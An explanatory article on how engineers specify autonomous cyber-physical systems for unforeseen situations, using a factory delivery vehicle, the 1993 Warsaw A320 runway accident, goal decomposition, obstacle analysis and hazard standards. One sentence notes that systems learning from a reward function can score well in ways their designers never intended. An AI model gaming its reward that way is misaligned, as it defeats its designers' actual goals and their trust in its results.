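# Specifying how autonomous and collaborative cyber-physical systems should act in situations their designers did not foresee

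## What are autonomous and collaborative cyber-physical systems?

A cyber-physical system uses software to sense and act on physical processes. Examples include cars, aircraft, medical devices, power grids, factory robots and the heating in an office block. Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation coined the term around 2006, but the idea is older. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) traces it to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who worked on the automatic aiming of anti-aircraft guns during the Second World War. Wiener's controllers used analog circuits and mechanical parts instead of digital computers. Like a modern aircraft, they had a feedback loop in which the physical process and the computation affect each other.

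A heated room illustrates the basic parts of a cyber-physical system. Engineers call the physical process being controlled the plant, here the room and its heater. The controller is the software that reads the temperature and switches the heater on or off. The environment is everything else that affects the room and that the controller cannot control, mainly the weather. The plant and controller need interfaces between them because the temperature changes continuously while software works in steps. A sensor samples the temperature at fixed intervals and sends the controller a number, and a converter turns the controller's output into a signal for the heater.

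Sanfelice, in *Analysis and Design of Cyber-Physical Systems*, describes such a room with one equation:

ż = −z + z_Δ·u₁ + u₂

Here z is the temperature of the room and ż the rate at which it changes; u₁ is 1 when the heater is on and 0 when it is off; u₂ is the temperature outside; and z_Δ is a constant for the heater's capacity. The room settles where the right-hand side equals zero, which is at the outside temperature when the heater is off and z_Δ degrees higher when it is on. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, describes the thermostat as a controller with two modes, On and Off, which changes mode when the temperature reaches a minimum or a maximum. If an engineer sets these limits at 19 and 21 degrees, those two numbers determine how the thermostat responds to every possible reading.

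### From automatic to autonomous

Thermostats and Mars rovers are both cyber-physical systems, but a way of specifying thermostats may be of little use for rovers. *Position paper on the challenges posed by modern applications to cyber-physical systems* (Allgöwer, Borges de Sousa and colleagues, 2019) proposes classifying cyber-physical systems on two axes. One is computation, roughly how much a system does with what it senses. The other is communication, which separates systems that work alone from systems that work in a group.

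The computation axis is based on Colonel John Boyd's loop from military strategy. A system takes in data (observe), works out what the data mean (orient), chooses among possible actions (decide), and carries out the choice (act). Simple systems skip some of these steps, and each higher class adds one.

| Steps of the loop | Single system | Group of systems |
|---|---|---|
| Observe, act | Automatic: a motor that keeps a pole balanced upright | Distributed: generators that keep a power grid in balance |
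| Observe, orient, act | Adaptive: driver assistance that recognises a lane and steers back into it | Connected: a fleet in which every car receives what one car has learned to recognise |
| Observe, orient, decide, act | Autonomous: a Mars rover, a fully driverless car | Collaborative: driverless cars that coordinate to avoid one another at a junction |

An automatic system follows a control rule that its designers fixed in advance. It handles physical quantities such as voltages and currents without attaching meaning to them. An adaptive system adds pattern recognition. For example, driver-assistance software interprets part of a camera image as a lane and steers when the car starts to leave it. The recognition may be very sophisticated, but the response is still close to a reflex. An autonomous system also attaches meaning to its actions. It treats a lane change as a step towards a destination,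 so it can assess whether the manoeuvre is necessary, safe or the best one available. Allgöwer and colleagues compare this level to deliberative thinking in humans, which includes working out what to do in new situations.

The classes are cumulative, so a driverless car is automatic and adaptive as well as autonomous. Products of the same kind can belong to different classes. A plain thermostat with two fixed limits is only automatic. In an earlier version of the paper, Allgöwer and colleagues gave a smart thermostat as an example of an adaptive system, because it learns which temperatures to aim for from past patterns and from when people are in the building.

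Groups also differ in how much they deliberate. The generators in a large power grid can make up for a shortage without deliberating. Each generator turns at a speed proportional to the grid's frequency, which falls when supply falls short of demand, so it can detect a shortage from its own speed without receiving a message. If a one-gigawatt generator drops out, Allgöwer and colleagues explain, the many others make up the loss within seconds by adding less than a megawatt each. In a collaborative system, by contrast, every member is autonomous and the members deliberately work towards a common objective. The collaboration may be brief, as when two cars start exchanging messages as they near a junction and stop once they have passed each other safely.

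### Five functions that separate autonomy from automation

In Boyd's loop, most of the difference between a thermostat and a driverless car lies in the "orient" and "decide" steps. Sifakis and Harel (2023), in *Trustworthy Autonomous System Development*, break these two steps down further. They define an autonomous agent as one that can achieve several coordinated goals without human intervention and adapt as its surroundings change. They attribute this ability to five functions working together.

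Autonomous systems use perception and reflection to understand their surroundings. In a driverless car, perception identifies objects of known kinds in raw images and signals, such as three cars, a pedestrian and a traffic light, and determines their positions and speeds. Neural networks usually do this. Reflection combines the results into a model of the scene, including the moves each road user could make next, and keeps the model up to date.

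Goal management and planning make the decisions. Goal management picks predefined goals that are compatible with one another in the current state of the model. A goal may be to avoid something, such as a collision, or to achieve something, such as arrival at an address or low fuel consumption. Planning then computes the braking, acceleration and steering that should achieve the chosen goals. The remaining function, knowledge management, maintains the concepts and methods that the other four use. It can add a new concept, or a new goal in response to a change in the surroundings.

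The system does all this in a repeating cycle. For safe driving, one cycle might last about a tenth of a second, and reaching a destination may take hundreds of thousands of cycles. Any goal the system adopts in one cycle therefore has to fit with its unfinished goals from earlier cycles.

A thermostat or a lift needs none of the five functions. According to Sifakis and Harel, such systems receive digital data and pursue very simple goals, so a static control policy is enough. A thermostat receives the temperature as a number, so it needs no perception to interpret it. It needs no model of the scene, because it measures the quantity that matters. It has one fixed goal, so it doesn't have to choose between goals. Its designers did the planning when they wrote the control rule, and the rule works without the thermostat learning anything new.

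Sifakis places three machines between the thermostat and the driverless car, each facing greater demands than the last. An automatic train shuttle usually has a precomputed controller for safety, and computes commands as it runs only to adapt to the load and improve comfort. A chess robot has no precomputed controller and must choose among strategies as the game proceeds, though the rules are static and the board does not change between moves. A football-playing robot has to plan while the other players are moving. The driverless car must also deal with an unpredictably changing number of other road users, under traffic rules that are hard to formalise.

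Where autonomy begins on this scale is partly a matter of convention. In 2018 Sifakis counted an agent as autonomous if it used at least one of the five functions, with human operators supplying the rest. By that definition, the lane-keeping car that Allgöwer and colleagues class as adaptive would be autonomous. The 2023 account, in which autonomy results from all five functions in combination, is stricter. It suits questions of specification better, because a driver who still chooses the goals can compensate for a gap in the specification. The hard cases are systems that select goals and plan their own actions without a human operator, including in situations new to them.

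### Requirements, specifications and assumptions

Engineers distinguish three kinds of statement when they write down what people want from a system. Zave and Michael Jackson worked out the distinction in a 1997 paper, "Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering", which is summarised on *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo page for students. A requirement is a condition that stakeholders want to be true in the world. A specification states precisely what the system itself must do or bring about, so that engineers can build and check the system against it. An environment assumption is a statement about the system's surroundings that the specification relies on.

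In the heated room, the requirement is that the temperature stays between 19 and 21 degrees. The specification is the switching rule. One assumption is that the heater is strong enough for the local winter. If it can heat the room to at most 20 degrees above the outside temperature, then when it is −5 outside the room settles at 15, and the occupants are cold even though the thermostat follows its specification exactly.

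According to Allgöwer and colleagues, requirements document the system, guide the engineers who develop the design models, and provide the criteria for judging test results. Teams write them at the beginning of development, and they affect every later phase. A gap in the requirements can go unnoticed through both design and testing, because tests compare the system with the written requirements.

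### A delivery vehicle in a factory yard

Harel, Marron and Sifakis (2020), in *Autonomics*, use the example of a driverless vehicle that makes deliveries on a factory floor and in the yard outside. This vehicle is simpler than a driverless car on public roads but far more complex than a thermostat. Its developers may use some ready-made components, such as the motor, the cameras and a steering mechanism that accepts a desired angle for the front wheels. They have to design the vehicle's behaviour: scheduling the work, planning routes, controlling travel, and gripping and carrying packages.

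The difficulty lies in the surroundings. Some machines on the factory floor are only obstacles, while others are delivery points. People, equipment and other vehicles move about the yard, and many of the people neither use nor operate the vehicle. Even in a routine handover, where the vehicle gives a worker a fragile package and takes another in exchange, the worker needs a way to tell when the vehicle has a firm hold, and the vehicle needs a way to detect when the worker has one. Several such vehicles sharing a list of deliveries would form a collaborative system.

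A competent team would think of collisions, flat batteries and stop signs. Harel and colleagues also describe events that such a team could easily miss:

- A worker drops a contact lens, which the vehicle's cameras cannot pick out, and has to find some way of stopping the vehicle immediately.
- Emergency work blocks the programmed route, and the vehicle's own search does not turn up a detour, although there is a wheelchair ramp behind one of the buildings.
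- The vehicle crosses a puddle while people are walking past, and may splash them.

These events cause different kinds of failure. The lens causes perception to fail, which better route planning would not fix. The blocked road causes a failure in planning or in the knowledge behind it. A worker could explain about the ramp in one sentence if the vehicle were able to accept the instruction. With the puddle, perception and planning may both work perfectly. The system detects the water and the people and computes a quick path that hits nobody, but it soaks someone because nobody gave it a goal of keeping passers-by dry. An unforeseen situation is therefore one that the designers did not describe, or a combination of familiar conditions that they did not consider, such as a puddle near pedestrians.

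Sifakis and Harel point out that the rigorous engineering methods behind standards such as ISO 26262, which covers the functional safety of road vehicles, assume that engineers know the requirements from the start and can state them clearly. They consider this unrealistic even for complex systems with no autonomy, since companies often build those by modifying older ones. An autonomous system adds a further problem, because it often has to make decisions in situations that nobody anticipated when the requirements were written. The team behind the delivery vehicle has to specify its behavior before anyone has thought of the lens, the ramp or the puddle, and the vehicle will still have to do something in each case.

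## How does saying what a system should achieve differ from saying how it should behave?

The team behind the factory delivery vehicle can specify it with two kinds of statement. A behavioural statement pairs a condition with an action, such as braking if a stationary obstacle lies ahead and the stopping time is under a second. A statement of ends, usually called a goal, describes a result and leaves the actions open. For example, the package must reach building C by noon, undamaged, without anyone getting hurt. The thermostat's two temperature limits form a complete behavioural specification. For the delivery vehicle, the team has to decide how much to write in each form, and the choice affects how the vehicle responds to a puddle nobody foresaw.

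### One task, specified three ways

Harel and colleagues illustrate the choice with the seemingly trivial job of cleaning floors. An employer wants to automate it completely for the first time and has to tell the developers what to build. The specification could list actions, such as where and how to sweep. It could list objects, meaning the kinds of dirt to remove and where to remove them from. Or it could describe the end state, meaning how the floors and shelves should look when the job is done. The table gives an invented example of each.

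| | Actions | Objects | End state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | Sweep every aisle from north to south, twice | Remove dust, crumbs and spilled liquid from the floor | At 6 a.m. there is no visible dirt on the floor or shelves |
| Test | Compare the recorded route with the written one | Scatter samples of each kind and look for what is left | Inspect the rooms at 6 a.m. |
| A power cable lies across an aisle | No instruction mentions cables, so the machine drives into it or stops | The cable is not dirt, but there may be dust under it | The machine has to clean under the cable, and could lift it, unplug it or cut it |

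The action list is the easiest to test, because nobody has to agree on what "clean" means, but it covers only the cases its writers foresaw. The end state still applies when someone rearranges the furniture or leaves a cable out. However, the machine must then choose how to reach it and work out everything the employer took for granted. Harel and colleagues ask how anyone would tell the developers, and the system, about moving small objects, unplugging devices that are in the way, or the risk of breaking something. A human cleaner knows without being told that it is fine to unplug a desk lamp but not a freezer. Systems that learn from a reward function have the same weakness, since they can find ways to score well that the function's designers never intended.

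Some of these side conditions become apparent only when people watch the system at work. Harel and colleagues describe a vehicle that repeats its path so precisely that it wears down the floor or the grass. It would pass tests of both its route and its deliveries. The owners might require the vehicle to vary its path. They might instead publish a list of surfaces that can withstand the wear, which adds an environment assumption without changing the vehicle's behaviour.

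### From a requirement to a specification

A person who writes a goal is talking about the world, while a programmer needs instructions that refer to sensors and motors. Zave and Jackson connected the two with one relation:

K, S ⊢ R

R is the requirement and S is the specification of the machine. K is domain knowledge, meaning statements about the surroundings that hold whatever the machine does, including the environment assumptions. The symbol ⊢ means "entails", so if K is true and the machine satisfies S, R must follow by logic alone. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, writes E instead of K and describes the difference between requirements and domain knowledge as one of grammatical mood. A requirement expresses a wish, and domain knowledge expresses a claimed fact. The difference matters in practice because engineers can negotiate or weaken a wish but not a law of nature,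 as van Lamsweerde points out in *From Worlds to Machines*.

Jackson's example is a lift. The requirement is that the car comes to the floor where someone pressed the button. The controller has no direct access to the car's position or speed. It can set the motor's direction, switch the motor on and off, and read a sensor at each floor. Domain knowledge has to fill the gap:

- With the motor on and set to "up", the car starts to rise within 0.2 seconds.
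- The sensor at a floor is on while the car is anywhere from 8.25 inches below that floor to 0.25 inches above it.
- When the motor switches off, the car rises another 8 inches and halts.

The specification is then to set the direction to "up", switch the motor on, wait for the sensor at the right floor and switch the motor off. The sensor comes on when the car is 8.25 inches below the floor, and the car travels 8 more inches before stopping a quarter of an inch short. Suppose a mechanic later fits a brake that stops the car after 5 inches. The controller would still satisfy its specification, but passengers would face a step of more than three inches.

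Jackson requires S to break down into statements of two forms: "whenever c is true, cause e within time t" and "whenever c is true, do not permit e". The controller must be able to work out c from the signals it has received so far, and it must control e directly. Such a specification is entirely behavioural, while the requirement it serves states what the system should achieve. The engineers use K to reason from one to the other before anyone installs the lift. An autonomous system has to do part of that reasoning itself while it is running, so its designers need to give it goals and knowledge of its surroundings as well as rules.

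Some requirements can be stated precisely but have no specification S that would satisfy them. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. Ordinary lift equipment has no signal that identifies who pressed which button or who left, so no software can detect when to cancel the request, or meet the requirement, until somebody changes the equipment.

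### The Warsaw landing

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa Airbus A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway and hit an embankment. Two of the 70 people on board died. The official account, Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw's *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), sets out the rules for the aircraft's three means of braking:

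- Ground spoilers, which are panels on the wings that destroy lift, extend if the shock absorbers on both main landing-gear legs are compressed, or if the wheels on both legs are turning faster than 72 knots.
- Thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, deploy only if the shock absorbers on both legs are compressed.
- Wheel brakes work once the wheels on both legs reach 80% of a reference speed that the braking computer calculates.

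Spoilers and reversers can be disastrous in the air, so the designers needed a signal that would stand for being on the ground. For the reversers, the reasoning in Zave and Jackson's form looks like this:

- R: the reversers can deploy when the aircraft is on the runway, and at no other time.
- K: the aircraft is on the runway exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed.
- S: permit the reversers to deploy exactly when both shock absorbers are compressed.

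R follows from K and S, but K was false for nine seconds during the landing at Warsaw. The crew had banked the aircraft to counter a crosswind, and the right leg touched down first, 770 metres past the start of the runway. The left leg touched down at 1,525 metres, which left 1,275 metres of the 2,800-metre runway. Between the two touchdowns, the pilot was already trying to brake, but the spoilers and reversers stayed locked, as their specification required, and the crew could not override the lock.

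Both legs had to carry weight as well as touch the runway. Each shock absorber needs a load of at least 6.3 tonnes to compress, so the pair needs 12.6 tonnes. Leyman (1996), in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence*, estimated that at 152 knots, roughly the speed at first contact, the wings were still holding up 51.5 tonnes of an aircraft that weighed just under 59, leaving only 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. By this estimate, even a perfectly level touchdown would have left the systems locked for about four seconds. The assumption in K was sound at normal landing speeds, but this aircraft had crossed the start of the runway nearly 30 knots above its reference speed.

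Retellings of the accident often give a simpler rule. Van Lamsweerde states the faulty assumption as "the wheels turn if and only if the plane is moving on the runway", which is false when tyres slide on a film of water. Aquaplaning did occur, but in the official description wheel speed had no bearing on the reversers. Wheel speed was one of two ways to release the spoilers, and it had to be detected on both legs, so a left wheel in the air would have blocked this route even on a dry runway. Leyman gives another version, in which one leg on the ground plus sufficient wheel speed would have released both the reversers and the spoilers. The commission's version is safer to rely on. In every version, the designers used a measurable signal in place of the fact they cared about, and the signal did not match that fact during the landing.

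The braking rules were one cause among several. The Main Commission put the crew's decisions first, including the decision to continue the landing with a tailwind well over the permitted 10 knots, and listed the design of the braking system as a further influence. Leyman calculated that changing any one of three factors would have stopped the aircraft within the available 2,830 metres. It would have stopped after about 2,745 metres without the delay in braking, about 2,350 metres without aquaplaning, and 2,225 metres with air and ground speeds at the limits in the airline's own manual.

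A system given the goal "use reverse thrust on the runway and never in the air" instead of a fixed rule would still have had to determine from its sensors where it was. It could have used more evidence, such as the radio altimeter, which read zero from the first contact and stayed within two feet of zero. But it could also have wrongly determined in flight that it was on the runway, which is the error the fixed rule existed to prevent. The commission made a more modest recommendation, that Airbus look into letting the crew use spoilers and reversers in an emergency whether or not the conditions held.

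The case also depends on what "on the runway" means, because an aircraft could count as on the runway when one wheel touches or only when its full weight is on the ground. Jackson asks engineers to write down, for every basic term, a rule people can use to recognise what the term refers to in the world. He calls this rule a designation, and blames the lack of one for part of the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The control panel there indicated that a valve was shut when it was open, because the indicator was wired to the electromagnet that moved the valve and showed only whether the current was on.

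### Splitting goals until one agent can carry out each

The relation between K, S and R can be used to test a finished specification, but it gives little help in writing one. In goal-oriented requirements engineering, engineers start with a high-level goal and split it repeatedly into smaller ones. Van Lamsweerde and Letier, in *Handling Obstacles in Goal-Oriented Requirements Engineering*, use a version called KAOS, in which engineers can write goals in temporal logic. The main goal patterns are below, with examples for the delivery vehicle. C is the current condition, T is the target, and N is a new condition that ends the obligation.

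| Goal | Pattern | Meaning | Delivery vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieve | C ⇒ ◇T | Whenever C holds, T holds then or later | Every package it accepts reaches its address |
| Maintain | C ⇒ T W N | Whenever C holds, T stays true unless N happens | Once it has gripped a package, it keeps hold unless a worker has taken it |
| Avoid | C ⇒ ¬T W N | Whenever C holds, T stays false unless N happens | While someone stands in its path, it does not advance unless the path clears |

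Two of the three patterns concern the whole course of events, so a statement of what a system should achieve need not be about the final state. A common combination is to reach one place without touching an obstacle on the way. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) describes this as a reach-avoid requirement.

Van Lamsweerde and Letier use an ambulance service as an example. One of its goals is to mobilise, within three minutes of a call, an ambulance that can reach the incident within 11 minutes. They split this into three subgoals: the incident is on file, an ambulance is allocated to it, and that ambulance is mobilised. The subgoals in any split must together entail the parent goal, and engineers can try to prove that they do. They may find several ways to split the same goal and can keep the alternatives side by side until they choose one.

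Splitting stops when each remaining goal can be carried out by a single agent, which may be a person, device or program. An agent can carry out a goal only if it controls the things that the goal mentions. KAOS calls a goal assigned to the new software a requirement, although in Zave and Jackson's terms it belongs to S. A goal assigned to a person or to existing equipment becomes an assumption, because the software generally cannot enforce it. In the delivery vehicle's handover, "hold the package until the worker has it" is a goal for the vehicle. "The worker takes hold of the package" is an assumption about the worker, and the design must allow for the worker not doing so.

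How far engineers must split a goal depends on the agents available. For an automatic vehicle, they have to continue down to routes, speeds and steering angles. An autonomous vehicle has a planner, so they can stop at "find a way to building C". Giving the vehicle goals is useful in practice because the planner can use a detour that no engineer wrote down. But if engineers stop early, nobody examines the more detailed steps, where side conditions such as keeping pedestrians dry tend to appear. The same procedure can divide goals among several autonomous systems, which then have to coordinate.

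### Asking what could defeat a goal

First drafts of goals tend to be too optimistic. The ambulance service's goal fails if the nearest vehicle is too far away, if the allocation takes too long or if the caller is confused about the location. In *Risk-driven Engineering of Requirements for Dependable Systems*, van Lamsweerde argues that many requirements are missed because engineers imagine ideal systems and so don't look for adverse conditions.

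Obstacle analysis makes the search systematic. An engineer negates a goal or an assumption and asks what could make the negation true, given what is known about the domain. The engineer then asks what could cause each answer, and repeats this until the causes are specific enough for experts to judge how likely and serious they are. For the likely and serious ones, engineers can change the goal, add requirements that prevent the failure or reduce its effects, or assign the goal to a different agent. Van Lamsweerde and Letier want this done early, while engineers can still change what people do and what the software does.

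Van Lamsweerde applies the method to a car that releases its own handbrake. The goal is for the brake to come off exactly when the driver wants to set off. A computer can't observe what a driver wants, so the design relies on a chain of three equivalences:

1. The handbrake is released if and only if the engine speed is rising.
2. The engine speed is rising if and only if the driver is pressing the accelerator.
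3. The driver is pressing the accelerator if and only if the driver wants to set off.

The engineer negates the second link and looks for a way the engine could speed up without anyone pressing the pedal. Starting the air conditioning speeds up the engine, so a driver who turns it on while parked could accidentally release the handbrake. One remedy is to ignore engine speed changes caused by the air conditioning. Another is to have the driver use a button or a spoken command instead of inferring the driver's wishes from engine speed.

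The same procedure applied to the A320's braking rules would start from "the aircraft is on the runway and a shock absorber is not compressed". This could happen if the aircraft touches down on one leg in a crosswind, or lands so fast that the wings still carry most of the weight. A pilot or an aerodynamicist could have identified both causes. The method is therefore limited by what the people using it know, and *Domain Knowledge in Requirements Engineering* (2025), a review of 75 papers, describes such knowledge as hard to acquire, formalise and keep up to date. Obstacle analysis helps engineers foresee some situations they would otherwise have missed, but an engineer who never thinks of air conditioning when designing a handbrake will not find that obstacle by negating sentences.

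### Ends that are means, and conduct that is an end

Which statements count as ends depends on where an engineer draws the boundary of the system. A lift passenger wants to reach the right floor, and running the motor is a means to that end. For the engineer designing the motor's electronics, running the motor is the end, and the currents in its windings are the means. Jackson makes the same point about the core of an operating system, whose programmers treat the other programs on the computer as part of the environment. In a goal tree, every goal between the top and the bottom is a means to the goal above it and an end for the goals below it.

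The boundary also moves as a product becomes more capable. Van Lamsweerde lists several designs for the handbrake. A single behavioural rule is enough if the driver presses a button, but if the car has to infer that the driver wants to leave, what the driver wants becomes part of the car's task, and the designers have to state it as a goal.

Some requirements are only about behavior, which is a harder problem for the distinction. Under the rules of the air, when two aircraft approach head-on and might collide, each has to turn right. If their only goal were to avoid a collision, either direction would be a reasonable choice for each aircraft on its own, but if one turned to its right and the other to its left, they would both move to the same side. The rule works because each pilot knows what the other will do. Even if a system reliably avoided collisions by some cleverer method of its own,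 other pilots would no longer know which way it would turn.

People on the ground rely on similar expectations. Harel and colleagues argue that autonomous systems must both be safe and appear safe, and mention a vehicle that startles someone by arriving silently at their side. A vehicle that always stopped five centimetres from the nearest person would meet the goal of hitting nobody, but few people would want to work near it. Designers could add the goal that people nearby can tell what the vehicle will do next, but the vehicle would then have to judge what people can tell. Rules that set a minimum distance and a speed limit are cruder, but much easier to build and check.

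However, a rule of conduct is easy to check only when a sensor can detect the condition that triggers it and the machine can directly perform the action it requires. Sogokon and colleagues note that drivers must take "reasonable care", a duty that specifies neither a condition nor an action. In a driving test, the examiner decides what it means. Even the head-on rule requires someone to judge whether there is a danger of collision. Sogokon and colleagues also describe a project that translated rules of the air into formal logic and checked a model of an unmanned aircraft against them. The project covered three short passages from a document of some 15,000 words, and they consider it impractical to formalise the whole document.

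The remaining difference is who works out the action, and when. For a system with given sensors and controls, a statement is behavioural if it leaves the system nothing to decide. The designers have done the reasoning in advance and built their assumptions about the world into the rule, as they did in the A320. If the system must still work out what to do, the statement specifies an end, and the system reasons with whatever knowledge it has at that moment.

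The delivery vehicle needs both goals and behavioural rules. Goals suit tasks such as finding a detour, where how to do it depends on circumstances that nobody can list. Behavioural rules suit actions that other people count on, and actions too dangerous to leave to the system's judgement. Rules can also apply in situations that nobody foresaw, if their conditions are broad enough. If the vehicle stops whenever anyone nearby shouts "stop", it will stop for the worker who has dropped a contact lens, even though no designer thought of lenses and the vehicle cannot see one.

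## Why can designers not list every situation in advance?

The team could deal with the contact lens, the blocked road and the puddle by adding all three to the requirements and then looking for more. Every new entry would give the delivery vehicle a tested response to one more situation. Marron, Limonad and colleagues (2020), in *Expecting the Unexpected*, give five reasons why such a list will never be complete:

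- People will invent new objects and machines after the vehicle goes into service. An update could prepare the vehicle for them, but the manufacturer may not offer one and the owner may not install it.
- Developers leave out some unlikely events to save time and money. They count on something else, such as help from people nearby, to deal with them.
- A successful product sells all over the world, so some buyers will use it in places its developers do not know.
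- Conditions combine in more ways than anyone can analyse, even with the best testing and verification tools.
- Criminals and hackers may attack the vehicle, and they look for weaknesses its developers did not prepare for.

With more effort, designers could list more situations, but not all of them. A bigger budget would let them cover more rare events, and visits to customers' sites would make unfamiliar places familiar. But a team that surveyed city streets in 2015 could not have found rented electric scooters lying across the pavement, because the rental companies did not exist yet. Unlike black ice, an attack becomes more likely when designers leave it off the list, because attackers look for methods the designers missed.

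Separate reasons for leaving situations out can also combine. A developer may reasonably leave out a rare event because a passer-by would help, and leave out empty yards because the product is meant for busy ones. If a customer then runs the vehicle in an empty yard at night, the rare event can happen with nobody there to help.

### Twenty conditions, a million combinations

Suppose the team describes the factory yard with 20 yes/no conditions, such as whether the ground is wet, whether it is dark and whether anyone is within five metres. The puddle problem came from a pair of conditions, and 20 conditions form 20 × 19 / 2 = 190 pairs. At five minutes a pair, the team could discuss them all in about 16 hours, or two working days.

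If the answers to 20 yes-or-no questions fully describe a yard at one moment, there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible descriptions. Designers who discussed each one for five minutes would need about ten years, working day and night. Each additional question doubles the number of descriptions, so 30 questions give more than a billion.

Most of these combinations need no special response, and some are impossible, but somebody has to work out which ones matter. The count also leaves out order and timing, which matter because a worker who steps behind the vehicle before it starts reversing is in a different situation from one who does so afterwards. A sequence of ten moments, each described by the 20 conditions, has 2²⁰⁰ possible forms, which is more than 10⁶⁰.

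Even these numbers make the method look better than it is, because we get them only by assuming that the team chose the right 20 conditions. If nobody listed puddles, none of the 190 pairs includes them.

### The 176 hazards of a driverless car

Engineers can shorten the list by listing hazards (dangerous states of the system) instead of situations. Sifakis and Harel cite a study of driverless cars that found 176 hazards in nine categories. The study came from a project by the car-parts supplier Continental and the University of Stuttgart. *A systematic approach based on STPA for developing a dependable architecture* (Lammering and Abdulkhaleq, 2016) presents the project's results in detail. STPA, or Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, is a method of finding ways a system can become dangerous even when none of its parts has failed.

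| Hazard category | Hazards |
|---|---|
| Control (loss of steering, braking or acceleration) | 47 |
| Model of the surroundings | 34 |
| Decision-making | 30 |
| Object detection | 23 |
| Security | 15 |
| Data communication | 10 |
| Localisation and mapping | 8 |
| Defect in a single electronic control unit | 5 |
| Road surface detection | 4 |

A list of 176 hazards is short enough to manage, but each hazard is very broad. One, the vehicle failing to detect a moving obstacle in front of it, covers both a deer at dusk and a runaway shopping trolley. Engineers still have to find the situations in which it could happen. The number of scenarios also depends on how analysts divide them. The 2016 presentation reports 229 hazardous scenarios, while *Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (Abdulkhaleq, Wagner and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the same project,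 reports 129. Both list 176 hazards.

Lammering and Abdulkhaleq put "ensuring completeness of hazards list" on their concluding slide, next to the shortcomings of their software. One of their seven top-level requirements is that the vehicle should react correctly in all situations, which is a reasonable goal but not something engineers can build or test.

Sifakis and Harel doubt that engineers can deal with hazards one at a time. The usual method gives each type of hazard its own mechanisms for detecting it, containing its effects, and recovering. This works well for a failed motor or a broken wire, because engineers know how such parts fail and can add a spare. But such failures are only a small part of what can go wrong for an autonomous vehicle. Many other dangers come from what people and animals do, and in an unpredictable environment the mechanisms would also have to cover combinations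 of hazards. The analysis is also slow, because experienced engineers have to work case by case and no tool can fully automate it.

### Narrowing where the system may work

Designers who cannot describe every situation can try to keep the system away from most of them. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work, such as certain roads, weather and speeds. In SAE International's six levels of driving automation, a level 4 car drives without human supervision but only inside its domain, and a level 5 car has no such limits. Sifakis and Harel see a large gap between levels 4 and 5. Inside a fixed area, a vehicle can have fewer kinds of encounter, its surroundings are more predictable, and the operator can install equipment that helps it perceive them.

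The owner of the factory yard could fence it, paint lanes on it and ban bicycles. Each measure adds an environment assumption. An operator can also shrink the domain later. The driverless taxi company Waymo stopped using freeways in May 2026 while it worked on how its cars handle construction sites, according to *Data*, a 2026 news report on the company's Phoenix service.

Narrowing the domain does not eliminate unforeseen situations. The contact lens, the ramp and the puddle could all occur on an ordinary day in the yard that the vehicle was made for. The description of the domain is itself a list, so it can include only conditions that someone thought of. For example, "dry ground, daylight, under 10 km/h" does not exclude a yard full of soap bubbles.

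The system also has to detect when it has left its domain. This is easy for some limits, since a satellite receiver can show that a vehicle has crossed a boundary on a map. Marron and colleagues give the example of a car trained to drive on the right that detects it is in a country where people drive on the left, and stops or hands over control. The car could use a map to identify the country, but that would help only if a designer had thought to make driving on the right a condition of the domain.

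Other limits are hard to measure. "No heavy rain" requires a way to judge how heavy the rain is, and the rain may impair the camera used to judge it. Conditions can also change during a journey. A car that detects snow on a mountain road is already outside its domain and still has to do something. Sifakis and Harel point out that if the car calls on a human driver, that person needs enough information and time to understand the situation before acting.

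### The scenario classes of ISO 21448

The functional safety standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics. Abdulkhaleq and colleagues argue that a safe product must also be free of hazards when everything is working. For example, a camera may work exactly as intended and still be unable to see through fog. A second standard for road vehicles, ISO 21448, covers such cases under the name "safety of the intended functionality". It sorts scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. The examples below are invented.

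| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A worker crosses the yard far ahead of the vehicle | Low sun blinds the camera as the vehicle leaves the building |
| Unknown | A balloon drifts past and the vehicle slows for no reason | Two workers carry a large mirror, and the camera shows an empty yard where they are |

Developers have to shrink the two hazardous classes. They can make a known hazardous scenario safe by adding a radar or lowering the speed, or they can remove it from the domain. They have to search for unknown hazardous scenarios through analysis, simulation and test drives. The mirror would count as known as soon as somebody wrote it down, so no team can list the unknown hazardous scenarios for its own product.

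The classes are useful because a team using them has to look for what it has missed, but they do not show how much is left. If a month of testing turns up nothing new, there may be little left to find, or the tests may all have been alike. The standard is also about injury to people, so the puddle would not count as hazardous in either row, because a soaked pedestrian is unhurt. And sorting scenarios does not settle what the vehicle should do when it meets an unknown one.

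### What driving experience can prove

Test driving seems to avoid the need for a list, because a fleet that drives far enough without killing anyone must be coping with whatever the roads contain, foreseen or not. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive.

Americans suffered 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Let F be the chance of a death in any one mile, so that at this rate F = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. The chance of getting through one mile without a death is 1 − F. If each mile is independent of the others, the chance of getting through n miles is (1 − F)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, n has to be large enough that a fleet with the human rate would have only a 5% chance of a clean record:

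(1 − F)ⁿ = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − F) ≈ 3.00 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet as dangerous as human drivers would drive 275 million miles without a death only one time in 20, and a more dangerous fleet would do so even less often. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

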